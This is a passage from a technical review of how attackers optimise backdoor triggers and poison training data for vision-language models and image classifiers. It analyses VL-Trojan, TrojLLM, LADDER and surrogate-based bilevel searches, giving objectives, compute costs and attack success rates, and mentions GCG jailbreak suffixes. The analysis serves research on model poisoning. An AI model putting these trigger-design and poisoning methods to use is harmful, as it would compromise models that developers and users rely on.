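where $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The best weight is $v^* = p\delta/(p\delta^2 + \lambda)$. With $p = \lambda = 0.01$, the trained model outputs 0.5 for a trigger of strength 1 and 0.8 for one of strength 2, so the stronger trigger is clearly better. But a clean model has $v = 0$ and outputs 0 for both.

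Querying a model that already has a backdoor isn't enough either. After training with strength 2, the weight is 0.4, so strengthening the trigger on the test picture alone raises the output at a rate of 0.4. If the developer had also trained on the stronger trigger, the weight would have been smaller, so the true rate is only 0.16.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) calls an exact solution intractable for a real network because it would require differentiating through the whole training procedure. An attacker can instead try to estimate both levels of the problem from queries, train a surrogate on each candidate trigger, or optimise a proxy that is easier to measure.

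### Estimating both levels from queries

The most direct attempt is the poisoning experiment that Liu, Lu and colleagues ran with their zeroth-order method, ZO-Min-Max. The victim was a logistic regression model, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The attacker adds the same perturbation $x$ to some of the training examples and solves

$$\max_{\|x\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \min_{\theta}\; \big[F_{\text{tr}}(x, \theta) + \lambda\|\theta\|^2\big],$$

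where $F_{\text{tr}}$ is the training loss. ZO-Min-Max alternates between the levels. It estimates the gradient for the perturbation from random nudges and takes one step to raise the loss, then does the same for the weights and takes one step to lower it.

The dataset had 1,000 synthetic examples with 100 features each, and 700 of the examples were used for training. The attacker poisoned 15% of the training data. With $q = 5$ random directions per gradient estimate and 50,000 iterations, the attack reduced test accuracy from 94% to below 70%, about as much as an attack using real gradients. Each estimate required 600 loss evaluations over 100 examples. With two estimates per iteration, the whole search required about 60 million evaluations, which was feasible only because the model is tiny.

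This attack plants no trigger and only makes the model worse on ordinary inputs. The mathematics is easier than for a backdoor because the attacker raises the same loss that training lowers. At the minimum of that loss, a small change in the weights barely changes it, so the indirect effect vanishes (a consequence of Danskin's theorem). A backdoor attacker cares about the loss on triggered test pictures, which differs from the training loss, so the indirect effect remains.

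The attack also needs an unusual kind of access. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe both levels as black-box because the attacker knows neither the training objective nor the clean data. But to estimate a gradient for the weights, the attacker has to submit chosen weights and get back the training loss. An ordinary VLM service doesn't allow this, since it accepts pictures and text rather than weights.

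The convergence proof also requires the inner problem to be "strongly concave". This means the training loss must be shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point and at least some fixed amount of upward curvature in every direction. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a loss of this shape, but a VLM does not. Swapping two units inside a neural network, along with their connections, gives different weights but exactly the same outputs, so there is normally no single best set of weights. The method might still work on a VLM, but the proof does not apply to that case.

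The number of trainable weights is another obstacle. The ratio $d/q$, which limits the accuracy of the gradient estimate, was $100/5 = 20$ in the experiment. Keeping that ratio with 7 billion trainable weights would take 350 million directions per estimate.

Later theory relaxes some of these conditions. *Optimal Zeroth-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2025) still describes the literature on derivative-free bilevel methods as scarce, and credits one earlier work with the first method that needs only function values at both levels. *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) proves convergence for some lower-level problems that aren't bowl-shaped. Its analysis relies on second-order stationary points, where the loss is flat and doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Developers often stop tuning a VLM after one or two passes through the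 data, whether or not the weights have reached such a point.

*Bi-ZOL* (2026) assumes a different kind of query, in which the optimiser submits an upper-level choice and receives the lower level's solution. It computes the choice's direct effect on the objective exactly and uses queries only to estimate how the solution changes with the choice. On incentive-setting problems, this worked better than treating the whole objective as a black box. In a poisoning attack, however, each query would require a complete training run, and the developer would have to hand over the resulting weights.

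### Training a surrogate on each candidate

An attacker with enough computing power can test each candidate trigger by poisoning a dataset with it, training a surrogate on that dataset and measuring the ASR on triggered test pictures. LADDER, for instance, trains a surrogate inside its evolutionary search. This approach captures the trigger's effects both on training and at test time, provided that the surrogate, its data and its training resemble the victim's.

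The obvious problem is time, because each evaluation requires a fine-tuning run. If one run took 20 minutes, the 78,000 evaluations estimated earlier for a 16-by-16 patch would take about three years on one machine. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, call even one more round of poisoning and retraining a VLM computationally prohibitive when the attacker wants a new target. That seems too strong for their own experiments, in which they fine-tuned on 3,500 image-caption pairs for one pass in batches of 128, or only 28 weight updates. But it is fair for a search over thousands of candidates.

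A cheaper approach is to train the surrogate and the trigger side by side. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, did this for image encoders that learn from unlabelled pictures, by pulling together the embeddings of altered copies of the same picture. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Add the current trigger to some pictures of the target class and mix these into the training data.
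2. Train the surrogate on this data for a few steps.
3. Adjust the trigger for a few steps, using the surrogate's gradients, so that triggered pictures get embeddings close to those of the target class.

From time to time they restart the surrogate from scratch, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

They also tested optimising the trigger without the surrogate's training, which simulates the victim's. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and attacked victims trained with two common methods, SimSiam and SimCLR. The full procedure reached an ASR of 84.6% with SimSiam and 91.3% with SimCLR. Without the simulated training, the ASR fell to 17.4% and 72.0%. A trigger that seems effective on a fixed model can therefore fail after training, and how badly it fails depends on the training method.

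Even the full procedure leaves out the indirect effect, because step 3 treats the surrogate's weights as fixed. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which presents an attack on models that classify the nodes of a graph, also treats the weights as fixed to save computation. This can work because the surrogate has already learned something about the current trigger. In the toy model, it would give a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.16, which still has the correct sign.

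An attacker can't learn from a surrogate how the victim will be trained, and small differences in training sometimes matter. SimCLR has a temperature setting that controls how strongly training pushes apart pictures that look alike. Sun and colleagues varied the victim's temperature and measured an ASR of 81.9% at 0.8, 26.8% at 0.5 and 10.2% at 0.1. A clean model puts about 10% of triggered pictures in the target class, so at the lowest temperature the backdoor had disappeared.

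Souri and colleagues reduce the amount of retraining further. Their trigger is a fixed, colourful patch that never appears in the training data. They optimise faint changes to correctly labelled training pictures instead, by minimising

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

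Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the training gradient from the altered pictures, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient that would train the model to misclassify pictures with the patch. If the two gradients point in the same direction, every step that fits the altered pictures also strengthens the backdoor.

This accounts for only the next training step, but the gradients change as the victim learns. Retraining the surrogate four times during the search raised the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 63.5% to 85.3%, and retraining it twice raised the ASR on ImageNet from 22% to 44%. Those victims had the same architecture as the surrogate. With a single surrogate and a victim of a different architecture, the ASR averaged about 30%.

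### Optimising a proxy

The option that takes the least compute is to measure a proxy on an existing model and hope that it predicts what training will do. For VLMs, a natural proxy is the distance between a picture's embeddings with and without the trigger, and *VL-Trojan* builds its search around embeddings in this way. Ordinary patches did poorly on OpenFlamingo, probably because they barely change the frozen encoder's output, and *VL-Trojan* addresses this problem.

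The proxy makes most sense when the developer keeps the encoder frozen, as in *BackdoorVLM*. An attacker with the same encoder can then measure exactly what embedding a triggered picture will have after training.

Measuring how far a trigger moves a picture's embedding doesn't show how it affects the layers that learn. A trigger might move every picture's embedding a long way, but each in a different direction, and so give those layers no consistent signal. The attacker also can't tell from the distance how many poisoned examples the backdoor needs. The measured distance may itself be wrong if the developer also tunes the encoder or the attacker has picked the wrong one.

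A proxy can fail badly when its assumption is false. Souri and colleagues tested Hidden-Trigger Backdoor, an older attack that alters training pictures so that a known pre-trained network represents them much like pictures with the trigger. They trained the victim models from scratch, so the models lacked the features the attack relied on. Its average ASR was 4.1%, compared with 80.5% for their own method.

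Lin and colleagues avoid the need for a prediction by optimising the trigger after the victim's training. To poison the data, they paste an ordinary thumbnail into the corner of each photograph they alter and replace the caption with a description of the thumbnail. The model learns to describe whatever is in the corner. Later, the attacker picks a new target caption, finds a picture that fits it, and searches for a faint pattern or a meaningless-looking patch that has nearly the same effect on a public encoder's features as the thumbnail of that picture.

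By then the victim's weights are fixed, so the search is a single-level optimisation. It still depends on how closely the public encoder matches the victim's. The visible thumbnails also need to be tested on a clean VLM as a control, since Lin and colleagues point out that a clean model may also describe a pasted picture.

### Searches that leave the weights alone

Some attacks described as "backdoor" or "Trojan" attacks avoid the two-level problem because nobody retrains the model. *TrojLLM* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) attacks language models that classify text by following a prompt. The attacker publishes a poisoned prompt on a prompt-sharing site, and a user adopts it because it classifies ordinary text well. When the input contains the trigger, the model outputs the attacker's chosen class.

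The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries choices and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. A small language model generates a string one token at a time. The attacker queries the victim model with the finished string, and the reward is the probability of the target class minus that of the most probable other class. The attacker adjusts the small model to make high-reward strings more likely.

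Searching for the prompt and the trigger together worked poorly, reaching an accuracy of 76.1% and an ASR of 52.9% on a movie-review task with the language model RoBERTa-large. Xue and colleagues therefore split the search into stages. They first found a prompt that classified well, then kept it fixed while searching for a trigger, which brought accuracy to 91.9% and the ASR to 93.7%. Finally, they added a few tokens to the prompt to strengthen the attack, which raised accuracy to 93.7% and the ASR to 96.7%.

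The method also works when the model returns only a class. The attacker then assigns that class a probability of 1 and the others 0. Across four models, this lowered the average ASR only from 94.9% to 93.7%. On GPT-4, the ASR was 96.8%. However, some of the triggers for the review task were ordinary words of praise. If the target class was "positive", part of the effect may come from what the words mean.

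*TrojLLM* shows that query-only search can find short text triggers for a fixed model. The attacker can test every candidate immediately and accurately on the model under attack, and writes the poisoned prompt directly instead of waiting for a model to learn from poisoned examples. The results therefore don't show whether a VLM would learn such a trigger from its training data, or how many examples that would take. The tasks were also text-only, and most had two possible answers.

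Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, go further by altering neither the weights nor the prompt. Their "Backdoor-as-a-Service" looks for an image overlay that makes an existing classifier perform a different task. A genetic search, a form of evolutionary search, starts with 32 random overlays and favours those that best separate two groups of pictures. Each overlay divides the picture into regions and changes their brightness or colour, for example.

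In one test, a classifier of handwritten digits told the letters A and B apart, with the answer "4" read as A and "8" as B. It was right 96.5% of the time, though the letters already look rather like those digits. In the other, a classifier for sexual or violent images sorted photographs of faces. Over three runs, it matched the dataset's labels for "black" and "white" in 73% to 86% of cases. For age and gender, it matched 64% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%.

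Finding a single overlay for the face tasks could take about 26 million queries. The search took around five hours on a local machine, but a commercial service could limit or detect that much traffic. Cerreta and Costa call the method fully black-box, but they choose which regions to alter using a saliency technique whose original form computes gradients through the model, so the search requires access to the model's weights unless they replaced that step.

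This is closer to an adversarial attack that exploits patterns the classifier picked up in normal training. It is not a backdoor by the definitions used here, because the classifier never learned to respond to the overlay. A poisoner has to teach the model a new association through examples and preserve its other behaviour, and this experiment tests neither.

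## Text triggers found by querying a text encoder

Liang and colleagues' VL-Trojan is the most direct example of a black-box search for a VLM backdoor trigger. The attacker finds the text trigger by querying a text encoder, but needs gradients to make the accompanying image trigger.

When the image encoder is frozen, the rest of the model receives nearly identical embeddings for clean and poisoned examples, which creates a conflict between them. Both triggers address this conflict by making the inputs more distinct. The attacker can add a patch that moves the image's embedding further from the clean one, or change the accompanying instruction.

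### A search over characters

Take $N$ ordinary instructions $t_1, \dots, t_N$, such as requests to describe a picture, and write $t_i \oplus s$ for an instruction with the string $s$ added. If $T$ is the text encoder, the search looks for the string that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(T(t_i \oplus s),\, T(t_i)\big).$$

A string's score is the average cosine similarity between each instruction with the string and the same instruction without it, and lower scores are better. For example, a string that gives similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 on two instructions scores 0.8, which is worse than a score of 0.6.

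The formula does not use an image, a target answer or poisoned training, so an attacker can reuse the same string to target the answer "turtle" instead of "banana". But the score is only a proxy for how easily a model will learn the backdoor.

Liang and colleagues use this average to rank the strings in their beam search over characters. They encode the clean instructions once and store the results, then test each candidate string by appending it to every instruction. Strings from earlier rounds stay in the ranking, and the search returns the string with the lowest average from any round, so the result can be shorter than the length limit.

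Suppose the attacker allows 36 characters (26 letters and 10 digits), keeps 3 strings per round, stops at 5 characters and averages over 100 instructions. The first round tests 36 strings on 100 instructions, and each of the other four rounds tests $3 \times 36 = 108$ strings:

$$36 \times 100 + 4 \times (108 \times 100) = 3{,}600 + 43{,}200 = 46{,}800 \text{ encodings}.$$

The stored clean instructions add another 100 encodings. Testing every five-character string would take about 6 billion. The attacker can reduce the search to 4,680 encodings by averaging over 10 instructions instead of 100. Because requests to describe a picture resemble one another, this small sample may be good enough.

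The search needs embeddings, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide. Some companies sell embeddings through a separate interface, but the model that produces them may not be the one that reads prompts in the company's chat product. An attacker would probably download an open text encoder and run the search locally, since processing 46,800 short texts takes little compute. The attacker would then have the encoder's weights too, but the search would still be useful because text is discrete and the search doesn't need gradients.

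It is also doubtful that the victim model contains the text encoder used in the search. OpenFlamingo takes only its image encoder from CLIP and processes the user's words with a separate language model from the MPT or RedPajama family. The surrogates in the experiments are CLIP models, which suggests that the trigger string comes from a CLIP text encoder. If so, the attacker has tuned the string to a component that OpenFlamingo doesn't contain, and the text trigger would depend on transfer in every experiment, including those in which the attacker has the victim's exact image encoder.

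Experiments are needed to determine whether a string that has an unusual CLIP embedding is also easy for a language model to learn. The choice of image patch matters so much because an image encoder can discard a small patch almost entirely. The argument for optimising the patch doesn't automatically apply to text, because a language model receives every token of the prompt, so even an arbitrary string can affect its output.

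Another, smaller mismatch is that the search scores each string at the end of the instructions, whereas Liang and colleagues describe inserting the finished trigger into the poisoned instructions at random. A text encoder may respond differently to the same string in the middle of a sentence, so the similarity the attacker measured only approximates the similarity in the training data.

### The image trigger

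A small network called a generator turns random numbers into a patch, which is the image trigger. The attacker pastes the patch onto pictures, runs them through CLIP's image encoder and adjusts the generator to reduce a loss with two terms.

Let $E$ be the image encoder, $T$ the text encoder of the same CLIP model, $x_i$ a clean picture, $\hat{x}_i$ the picture with the patch, and $y_i$ the correct answer. The first term is

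$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i), E(x_i)\big) + \cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i), T(y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Minimising this objective pushes the patched picture's embedding away from those of the original picture and the correct answer. CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, so the picture can be compared with the answer. Moving the picture away from the answer gives the attacker some control over the kind of change, since a patched picture that still matches the correct answer has kept much of its meaning.

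The second term is

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(E(\hat{x}_i), E(\hat{x}_{i+1})\big),$$

which pulls patched pictures towards one another. It compares only neighbours in each shuffled batch, so a batch of 100 needs 99 comparisons instead of 4,950 for all pairs. The total loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_1 + \beta\mathcal{L}_2$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance.

The first term may not be enough, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose two clean pictures both have embeddings that point east. A patch could turn one north and the other south. Each would then be at right angles to its original, but the two would point in opposite directions, giving the trainable layers no consistent signal. If the patch turned both north, they would be just as far from the originals and would also point the same way. Liang and colleagues took this idea from earlier work on poisoned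 models with trainable image encoders, which learn by themselves to put triggered pictures in a separate cluster. They designed their patch to produce the same clustering in a frozen encoder.

Each step of this optimisation backpropagates the loss through the image encoder to the patch's pixels and then to the generator, so the attacker needs the encoder's weights. The optimisation uses only the pictures the attacker plans to poison, so it takes little compute.

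To see what each term contributes, they poisoned 0.25% of a training set, about 58 examples, and tested the trained models on photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset. An ordinary patch had an ASR of 0.66%. A patch optimised only for the first term, separation from the clean pictures, reached 88.96%. One optimised only for the second term, clustering, reached 16.64%, and one optimised for both reached 96.68%. Separation matters most, and clustering alone does little because the cluster can still lie among the clean pictures.

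In the same test, where the attacker had the victim's image encoder, the text trigger alone had an ASR of 0.96%. Adding it to the full image trigger raised the ASR from 96.68% to 97.86%. So the text trigger, which is the part of VL-Trojan that comes from a black-box search, had almost no effect. Liang and colleagues conclude that it needs a higher poisoning rate.

### Results with the victim's image encoder

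The main experiments used 116 poisoned examples, or 0.5% of LADD, a set of pictures with requests to describe them. Each had the patch in the picture, the string in the instruction and a response about a banana. Training made three passes over the data, so the model saw roughly 70,000 examples, counting repeats, of which 348 were poisoned.

After this training, the ASR was 99.82% on COCO and 99.90% on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. Liang and colleagues compared this with five older image triggers at the same poisoning rate. The best of these on COCO was BadNets, a plain patch, which reached 37.30%. Blended, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture, came next with 30.72%. Two triggers based on regular wave patterns or changes in the image's frequencies stayed below 1%.

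The backdoor also carried over between tasks. In a second training set, the model has to describe how two pictures differ. The attacker put the patch in one picture and wrote a response claiming that this picture showed a banana. The 116 poisoned examples were only 0.16% of this larger set, and the model had learned nothing about captioning from it. Yet when the testers asked for captions of COCO pictures containing the trigger, the ASR was 99.98%.

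The attack weakened with fewer poisoned examples, but its attack success rate (ASR) still exceeded 80% with only 23, or 0.1% of the captioning set. The older triggers had almost no effect at that poisoning rate. The ASR at this rate also varied with the target object and tended to be lower for longer target phrases, because a model has more to learn when the answer is a six-word description of a banana on a table than when it is a single word.

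Clean examples in the prompt weakened the older triggers but not VL-Trojan. OpenFlamingo can take several correctly captioned pictures before the one it has to describe, and Liang and colleagues tried up to four. They suggest that these examples draw the model's attention back to the content of the picture, which works against a patch that barely changes the embedding but less well against one that changes it substantially.

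VL-Trojan also succeeded on all three sizes of OpenFlamingo, with 3, 4 and 9 billion parameters. All three use the same CLIP image encoder, ViT-L/14, so they vary less than their sizes suggest, and a patch made for one can be used on the others.

### Where the 62.52 points come from

The abstract of *VL-Trojan* reports a gain of 62.52 points over earlier attacks shortly after describing the black-box text search, but the gain was measured in the setting where the attacker has the victim's image encoder. There, the attack reached 99.82%, compared with 37.30% for the plain patch. The image trigger alone reached 99.94%, slightly more than both triggers together, so the text trigger isn't needed for the gain.

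The size of the gain also depends on the dataset. On Flickr30K, the plain patch reached 52.80%, which reduces the difference to 47.1 points. A plain patch did far better with more poisoned examples in *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with VL-Trojan. That paper used a mixed training set of 350,000 examples. At the same poisoning rate of 0.5%, a plain patch reached 97.48% on COCO, according to the *Supplementary Material of “Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models”* (2025). But 0.5% of that set is 1,750 examples, 15 times as many as in the VL-Trojan test. The data also differed, so the number of examples may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a plain patch evidently does not always perform as poorly with frozen encoders as it did in 2024.

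In the abstract of VL-Trojan's journal version, published in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* in July 2025, Liang and colleagues report a much smaller gain of 15.68 points. If their attack still succeeds almost every time, the best competing trigger must now succeed about 84% of the time. The abstract also adds a claim of robustness across model architectures, but it mentions no comparison between the optimised text trigger and an arbitrary one.

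### Triggers made on the wrong encoder

For the black-box test, Liang and colleagues generated both triggers on surrogate CLIP models and used them to poison the same victim model, which had a ViT-L/14 encoder. The table shows the ASR on COCO.

| CLIP model used to make the triggers | Image trigger only | Image and text triggers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 (the victim's own) | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.10% | 97.72% |
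| ViT-H/14 | 0.68% | 99.64% |
| RN50 | 64.62% | 99.78% |

The image trigger failed almost completely when it was optimised on either of the other ViT encoders. It did much worse than the plain patch, which requires no model and reached 37.30% at the same poisoning rate. An attacker who guesses the encoder wrongly can therefore do worse by optimising a patch than by using a plain one. When the researchers plotted the victim's embeddings, images with patches from surrogate encoders did not separate from clean images, even though the patches had been optimised for that separation.

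RN50's result is surprising. It is a convolutional network, while the victim's encoder and the other two surrogates are transformers, so one would expect its patch to transfer worst. Chance variation in the test pictures can't explain the result. The scores move in steps of 0.02 points, which is consistent with 5,000 test pictures, and with that many the sampling error on 64.62% is under one point. But a different random seed for the generator or the victim's training might change the result a lot, and the table includes no repeated runs to check this. Three surrogates are also too few to show which kind of encoder an attacker should choose.

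With the text trigger added, all three surrogates gave success rates of at least 97.72%. Since two of the image triggers were nearly useless alone, the text trigger was probably responsible for most of the success in those cases. Alternatively, two weak triggers may reinforce each other during training. Liang and colleagues could have distinguished these explanations by testing the trained model on clean images with only the text trigger, but they report no such test. Results in *BackdoorVLM* support the first explanation, since text triggers typically overwhelmed image triggers when a poisoned dataset contained both.

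The figure of 23 poisoned examples comes from an attacker with the victim's image encoder, so it may not hold for a black-box attacker. The black-box attack worked with 116 examples but might well fail with 58. At that rate (0.25%), the text trigger alone reached only 0.96%, and an image trigger from the wrong encoder may add very little.

If the attack depends mostly on the text trigger, it is also less useful to attackers who neither write the prompt nor control software that does. A malicious picture can reach a VLM through a web page or an email attachment without the user noticing, but the instruction usually comes from the user. An odd string is easy to spot in a short question, so the search limits the trigger's length.

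### Does the search help?

The black-box test shows that a poisoned model learned to respond to a picture and instruction that both contained triggers. It doesn't show that the beam search was necessary, because the 2024 paper didn't test an unoptimised string, and the older attacks in its main comparison all use image triggers. The search would have contributed nothing if a random string of the same length also raised the attack success rate from 1.10% to around 97%.

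The closest available comparison is in the later paper. Liang and colleagues (2025) used OpenFlamingo with the same image encoder and the same 1-billion-parameter language model as the smallest VL-Trojan victim. They trained it on LADD with the same number of passes and the same batch size, and tested it on COCO. They did not include VL-Trojan itself, but they compared several other text triggers at a poisoning rate of 0.5%:

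- Arbitrary pairs of letters, scattered through the instruction, reached 4.78% with 6 characters and 54.38% with 12.
- A fixed, ordinary-looking phrase of 12 characters reached 51.28%.
- A 6-character string from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search that uses a language model's gradients to choose replacements, reached over 99%.

The choice of string can matter a great deal when there are few poisoned examples. A trigger of six arbitrary letters nearly always failed, while an optimised string of the same length nearly always worked. This makes it less likely that just any short string would have worked as well for VL-Trojan.

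However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimisation. GCG's string consisted of punctuation marks in an unusual order, and Liang and colleagues (2025) suggest that it worked because such symbols are very rare in the training data. If so, an attacker could pick six rare symbols by hand instead of running the search. Also, GCG's string always came as one block at the end of the instruction, whereas the letter pairs appeared at random positions, which gives the model a less regular pattern to learn.

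GCG was also built for a different purpose, to find suffixes that make safety-trained language models comply with harmful requests. Its success here shows that a string can be easy to learn even if it wasn't chosen for low similarity in a text encoder. VL-Trojan's measure may still be good, but these results don't show whether strings with lower similarity have higher ASRs.

Doubling the length of an arbitrary trigger from 6 to 12 letters raised its ASR from 4.78% to 54.38%. The relevant baseline for VL-Trojan therefore depends on how long its strings were, which the 2024 paper does not state. The paper also does not state which characters the search allowed or how many beams it kept.

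At higher poisoning rates, the choice of string hardly matters. Liang and colleagues (2025) also poisoned 5% of a training set whose questions they had reworded to be longer or shorter than the test questions. On Flickr30K, the 6-character letter pairs reached 97.32% and 99.12% in the two cases, compared with 99.12% and 99.91% for GCG. Even at about 1%, fixed text triggers did roughly as well as VL-Trojan in most of the tests in *BackdoorVLM*, though with different models and training. The benefit of the search, if there is one, is probably that the attacker needs fewer poisoned examples.

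A better test would compare a string with very low similarity, one with high similarity and several chosen at random, all with the same length, position and set of characters. The tester would poison the same 116 examples with each string, without any image trigger, and train the victim several times with each string. The attack in *VL-Trojan* trains on a single graphics card, so a few dozen runs would be practical. If the low-similarity string consistently worked best, that would be good evidence that the text encoder is a useful guide for choosing triggers.

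It would still be evidence about one family of models. In OpenFlamingo, instruction tuning changes about 1.05 billion parameters. The *Supplementary Material* reports that none of eight attacks exceeded an ASR of 3.2% on LLaVA when tuning changed only about 3 million parameters. VL-Trojan was not among the eight, and it did work on LLaVA-1.5 in *BackdoorVLM*, where training changed much more of the model. How much a trigger's design matters may therefore depend on how much of the model the developer chooses to tune, which the attacker can't observe.

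## Image triggers found by evolutionary search

The attacker needs gradients from an image encoder to make VL-Trojan's image trigger. LADDER and LFBA, two attacks from Delft University of Technology, search for image triggers without gradients. Both target image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, rather than VLMs.

The Delft researchers call both attacks "black-box", but neither search queries the victim model. The attacker scores each candidate trigger by briefly retraining a surrogate model on data poisoned with that trigger. The search chooses triggers without gradients, but the retraining uses them, as ordinary training does, so the attacker needs full control of the surrogate.

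### A trigger made of a few waves

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *LADDER*, build the trigger by changing a few low frequencies of the image. The attacker applies the discrete cosine transform to each colour channel, changes the strengths of three frequencies in each and converts the result back into pixels. With three channels, a trigger consists of nine changes, each with a size and a position in the spectrum. If each position counts as two coordinates, the search covers 27 variables, far fewer than the 3,072 pixel values in a 32-by-32 colour image.

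Each wave runs across the whole image, so it changes each pixel only slightly. On CIFAR-10, a typical pixel value changes by about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255.

The search covers only the lowest 18.3% of frequencies. Blurring and JPEG compression mostly remove fine detail, so a low-frequency trigger is more likely to survive them.

### Three scores that conflict

The attacker wants a trigger that the victim learns easily, that people don't notice and that still works after image processing. LADDER gives each candidate one score for each of these goals, and lower is better:

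$$O_1 = \sum_{(x,y)} \mathcal{L}(f'(x), y), \qquad O_2 = \|\delta\|_2, \qquad O_3 = \Big\|\sum_i (\nu_i - \nu_0)\Big\|_2 .$$

$O_1$ measures effectiveness as the loss of the surrogate $f'$ after retraining on data poisoned with the candidate. $O_2$ measures visibility, where $\delta$ lists the sizes of the changes. The transform preserves lengths, so $O_2$ is also the overall size of the change in pixels. $O_3$ is a proxy for robustness that grows as the changed frequencies $\nu_i$ move away from the lowest frequency, $\nu_0$. The attacker doesn't test robustness directly by blurring or compressing pictures during the search.

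A stronger trigger is easier to learn but also easier to see. The usual way to balance these two goals is to optimise a weighted sum of their scores, which Liu and colleagues tested with a gradient-based search on CIFAR-10. As they raised the weight on effectiveness from 0.425 to 0.475, the search went from producing faint triggers that often failed to producing visible ones that worked. At 0.45, the results varied widely over ten repeats. This search optimised pixels rather than frequencies, so the weights may not be the only cause of the instability.

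LADDER avoids the weighted sum by asking whether one candidate dominates another. A candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. It is non-dominated if no other candidate dominates it. Take three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Loss ($O_1$) | Size ($O_2$) | Distance from lowest frequency ($O_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 |
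| C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 7 |

B is better than C on all three scores, so B dominates C. A has a lower loss than B but is more visible, so neither dominates the other. A doesn't dominate C either, because C is less visible. A and B are non-dominated, so the search would drop C first.

Many non-dominated triggers are useless. For example, a trigger that barely changes the picture can be non-dominated just because no other trigger is as faint. The attacker therefore also sets preferred values for the three scores, and when the search can't keep every candidate, it favors those closest to these values.

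These preferences partly replace the weights. For 32-by-32 images, the preferred size was 0.4 and the preferred distance from the lowest frequency was 8. A typical difference in the distance score is thus much larger than one in the size score. The published algorithm doesn't rescale them, so the distance score would largely determine which competing candidates survive.

### The search step by step

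The surrogate starts out trained on clean data. The search then runs as follows:

1. Create 10 random triggers within the limits on strength and frequency.
2. Poison a subset of the data with one trigger, retrain the surrogate on it for 20 passes and compute the three scores. Restore the surrogate's original weights, so that it doesn't remember this trigger, and repeat for the other nine.
3. Make 10 new triggers by crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps parts of two existing triggers, such as the position of one wave. Mutation randomly shifts a strength or a position.
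4. Score the new triggers in the same way.
5. Pool the old and new triggers and keep 10 of the 20. The non-dominated ones go first, followed by those that become non-dominated once the first group is out of the pool, and so on. If a group is too large for the remaining places, keep the triggers closest to the preferred values.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 20 generations, then pick the trigger that comes closest to the best value found for each score.

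Old triggers keep their scores, so one search costs

$$10 + 20 \times 10 = 210 \text{ retrainings},$$

or 4,200 passes over the subset. When Liu and colleagues plotted how the population moves towards the preferred values, they ran 50 generations, which would take 510 retrainings.

They report a time of 421 seconds on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common image classifier, on a workstation with a single consumer graphics card. Without the effectiveness score, the only score that requires retraining, the time fell to 10 seconds. If the 421 seconds cover all 210 retrainings, each took about two seconds, or a tenth of a second per pass, so the subset must have been very small.

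### What LADDER achieved

Liu and colleagues tested LADDER on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet), traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (CelebA), none larger than 64 by 64 pixels. They poisoned 5% of the training data and used a surrogate model with a different architecture from the victim model.

The ASR ranged from 99.54% to 99.99%, and accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.23 points. However, a plain patch also reached 96.67% to 99.35% on these datasets. At this poisoning rate, a classifier learns almost any trigger, so the high ASR is weak evidence of the search's value. The clearer gain is that the trigger is less visible. On CIFAR-10, the size of the change was 0.32 for LADDER and 2.74 for the patch.

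The other headline result is an average ASR of 90.23% after image processing. The average covers eight settings, with two kinds of smoothing filter, brightness changes and JPEG compression each tested at two strengths. The accuracy figures match those for CIFAR-10, so the result seems to come from that dataset alone. Some of the processing was too harsh for a defender to use in practice. Even the milder Gaussian blur cut accuracy on clean images from 92.8% to 66.4%. Light JPEG compression lowered accuracy by only about one point, but the ASR was still 89.86%.

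Liu and colleagues say in their abstract that this robustness is 50.09 points above that of state-of-the-art attacks. That comparison includes three versions of LADDER itself that nearly always failed after processing. These versions were either restricted to other parts of the spectrum or free to use all of it. The best rival was the plain patch at 73.25%, which LADDER beat by 17 points.

The unrestricted version had an ASR of 99.94% on unprocessed pictures but averaged only about 7% over the eight settings. (The published average of 17.27% also counts the unprocessed pictures.) The evolutionary search did not find robust triggers when it could use the whole spectrum, so the robustness came mainly from the researchers' decision to allow only low frequencies.

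### How much the retraining contributes

Liu and colleagues also ran the search on CIFAR-10 with some of the scores left out:

| Scores used | ASR | Size of change | ASR after processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.99% | 0.32 | 82.52% |
| Effectiveness and visibility | 99.99% | 0.40 | 24.94% |
| Effectiveness and robustness | 99.85% | 3.51 | 93.84% |
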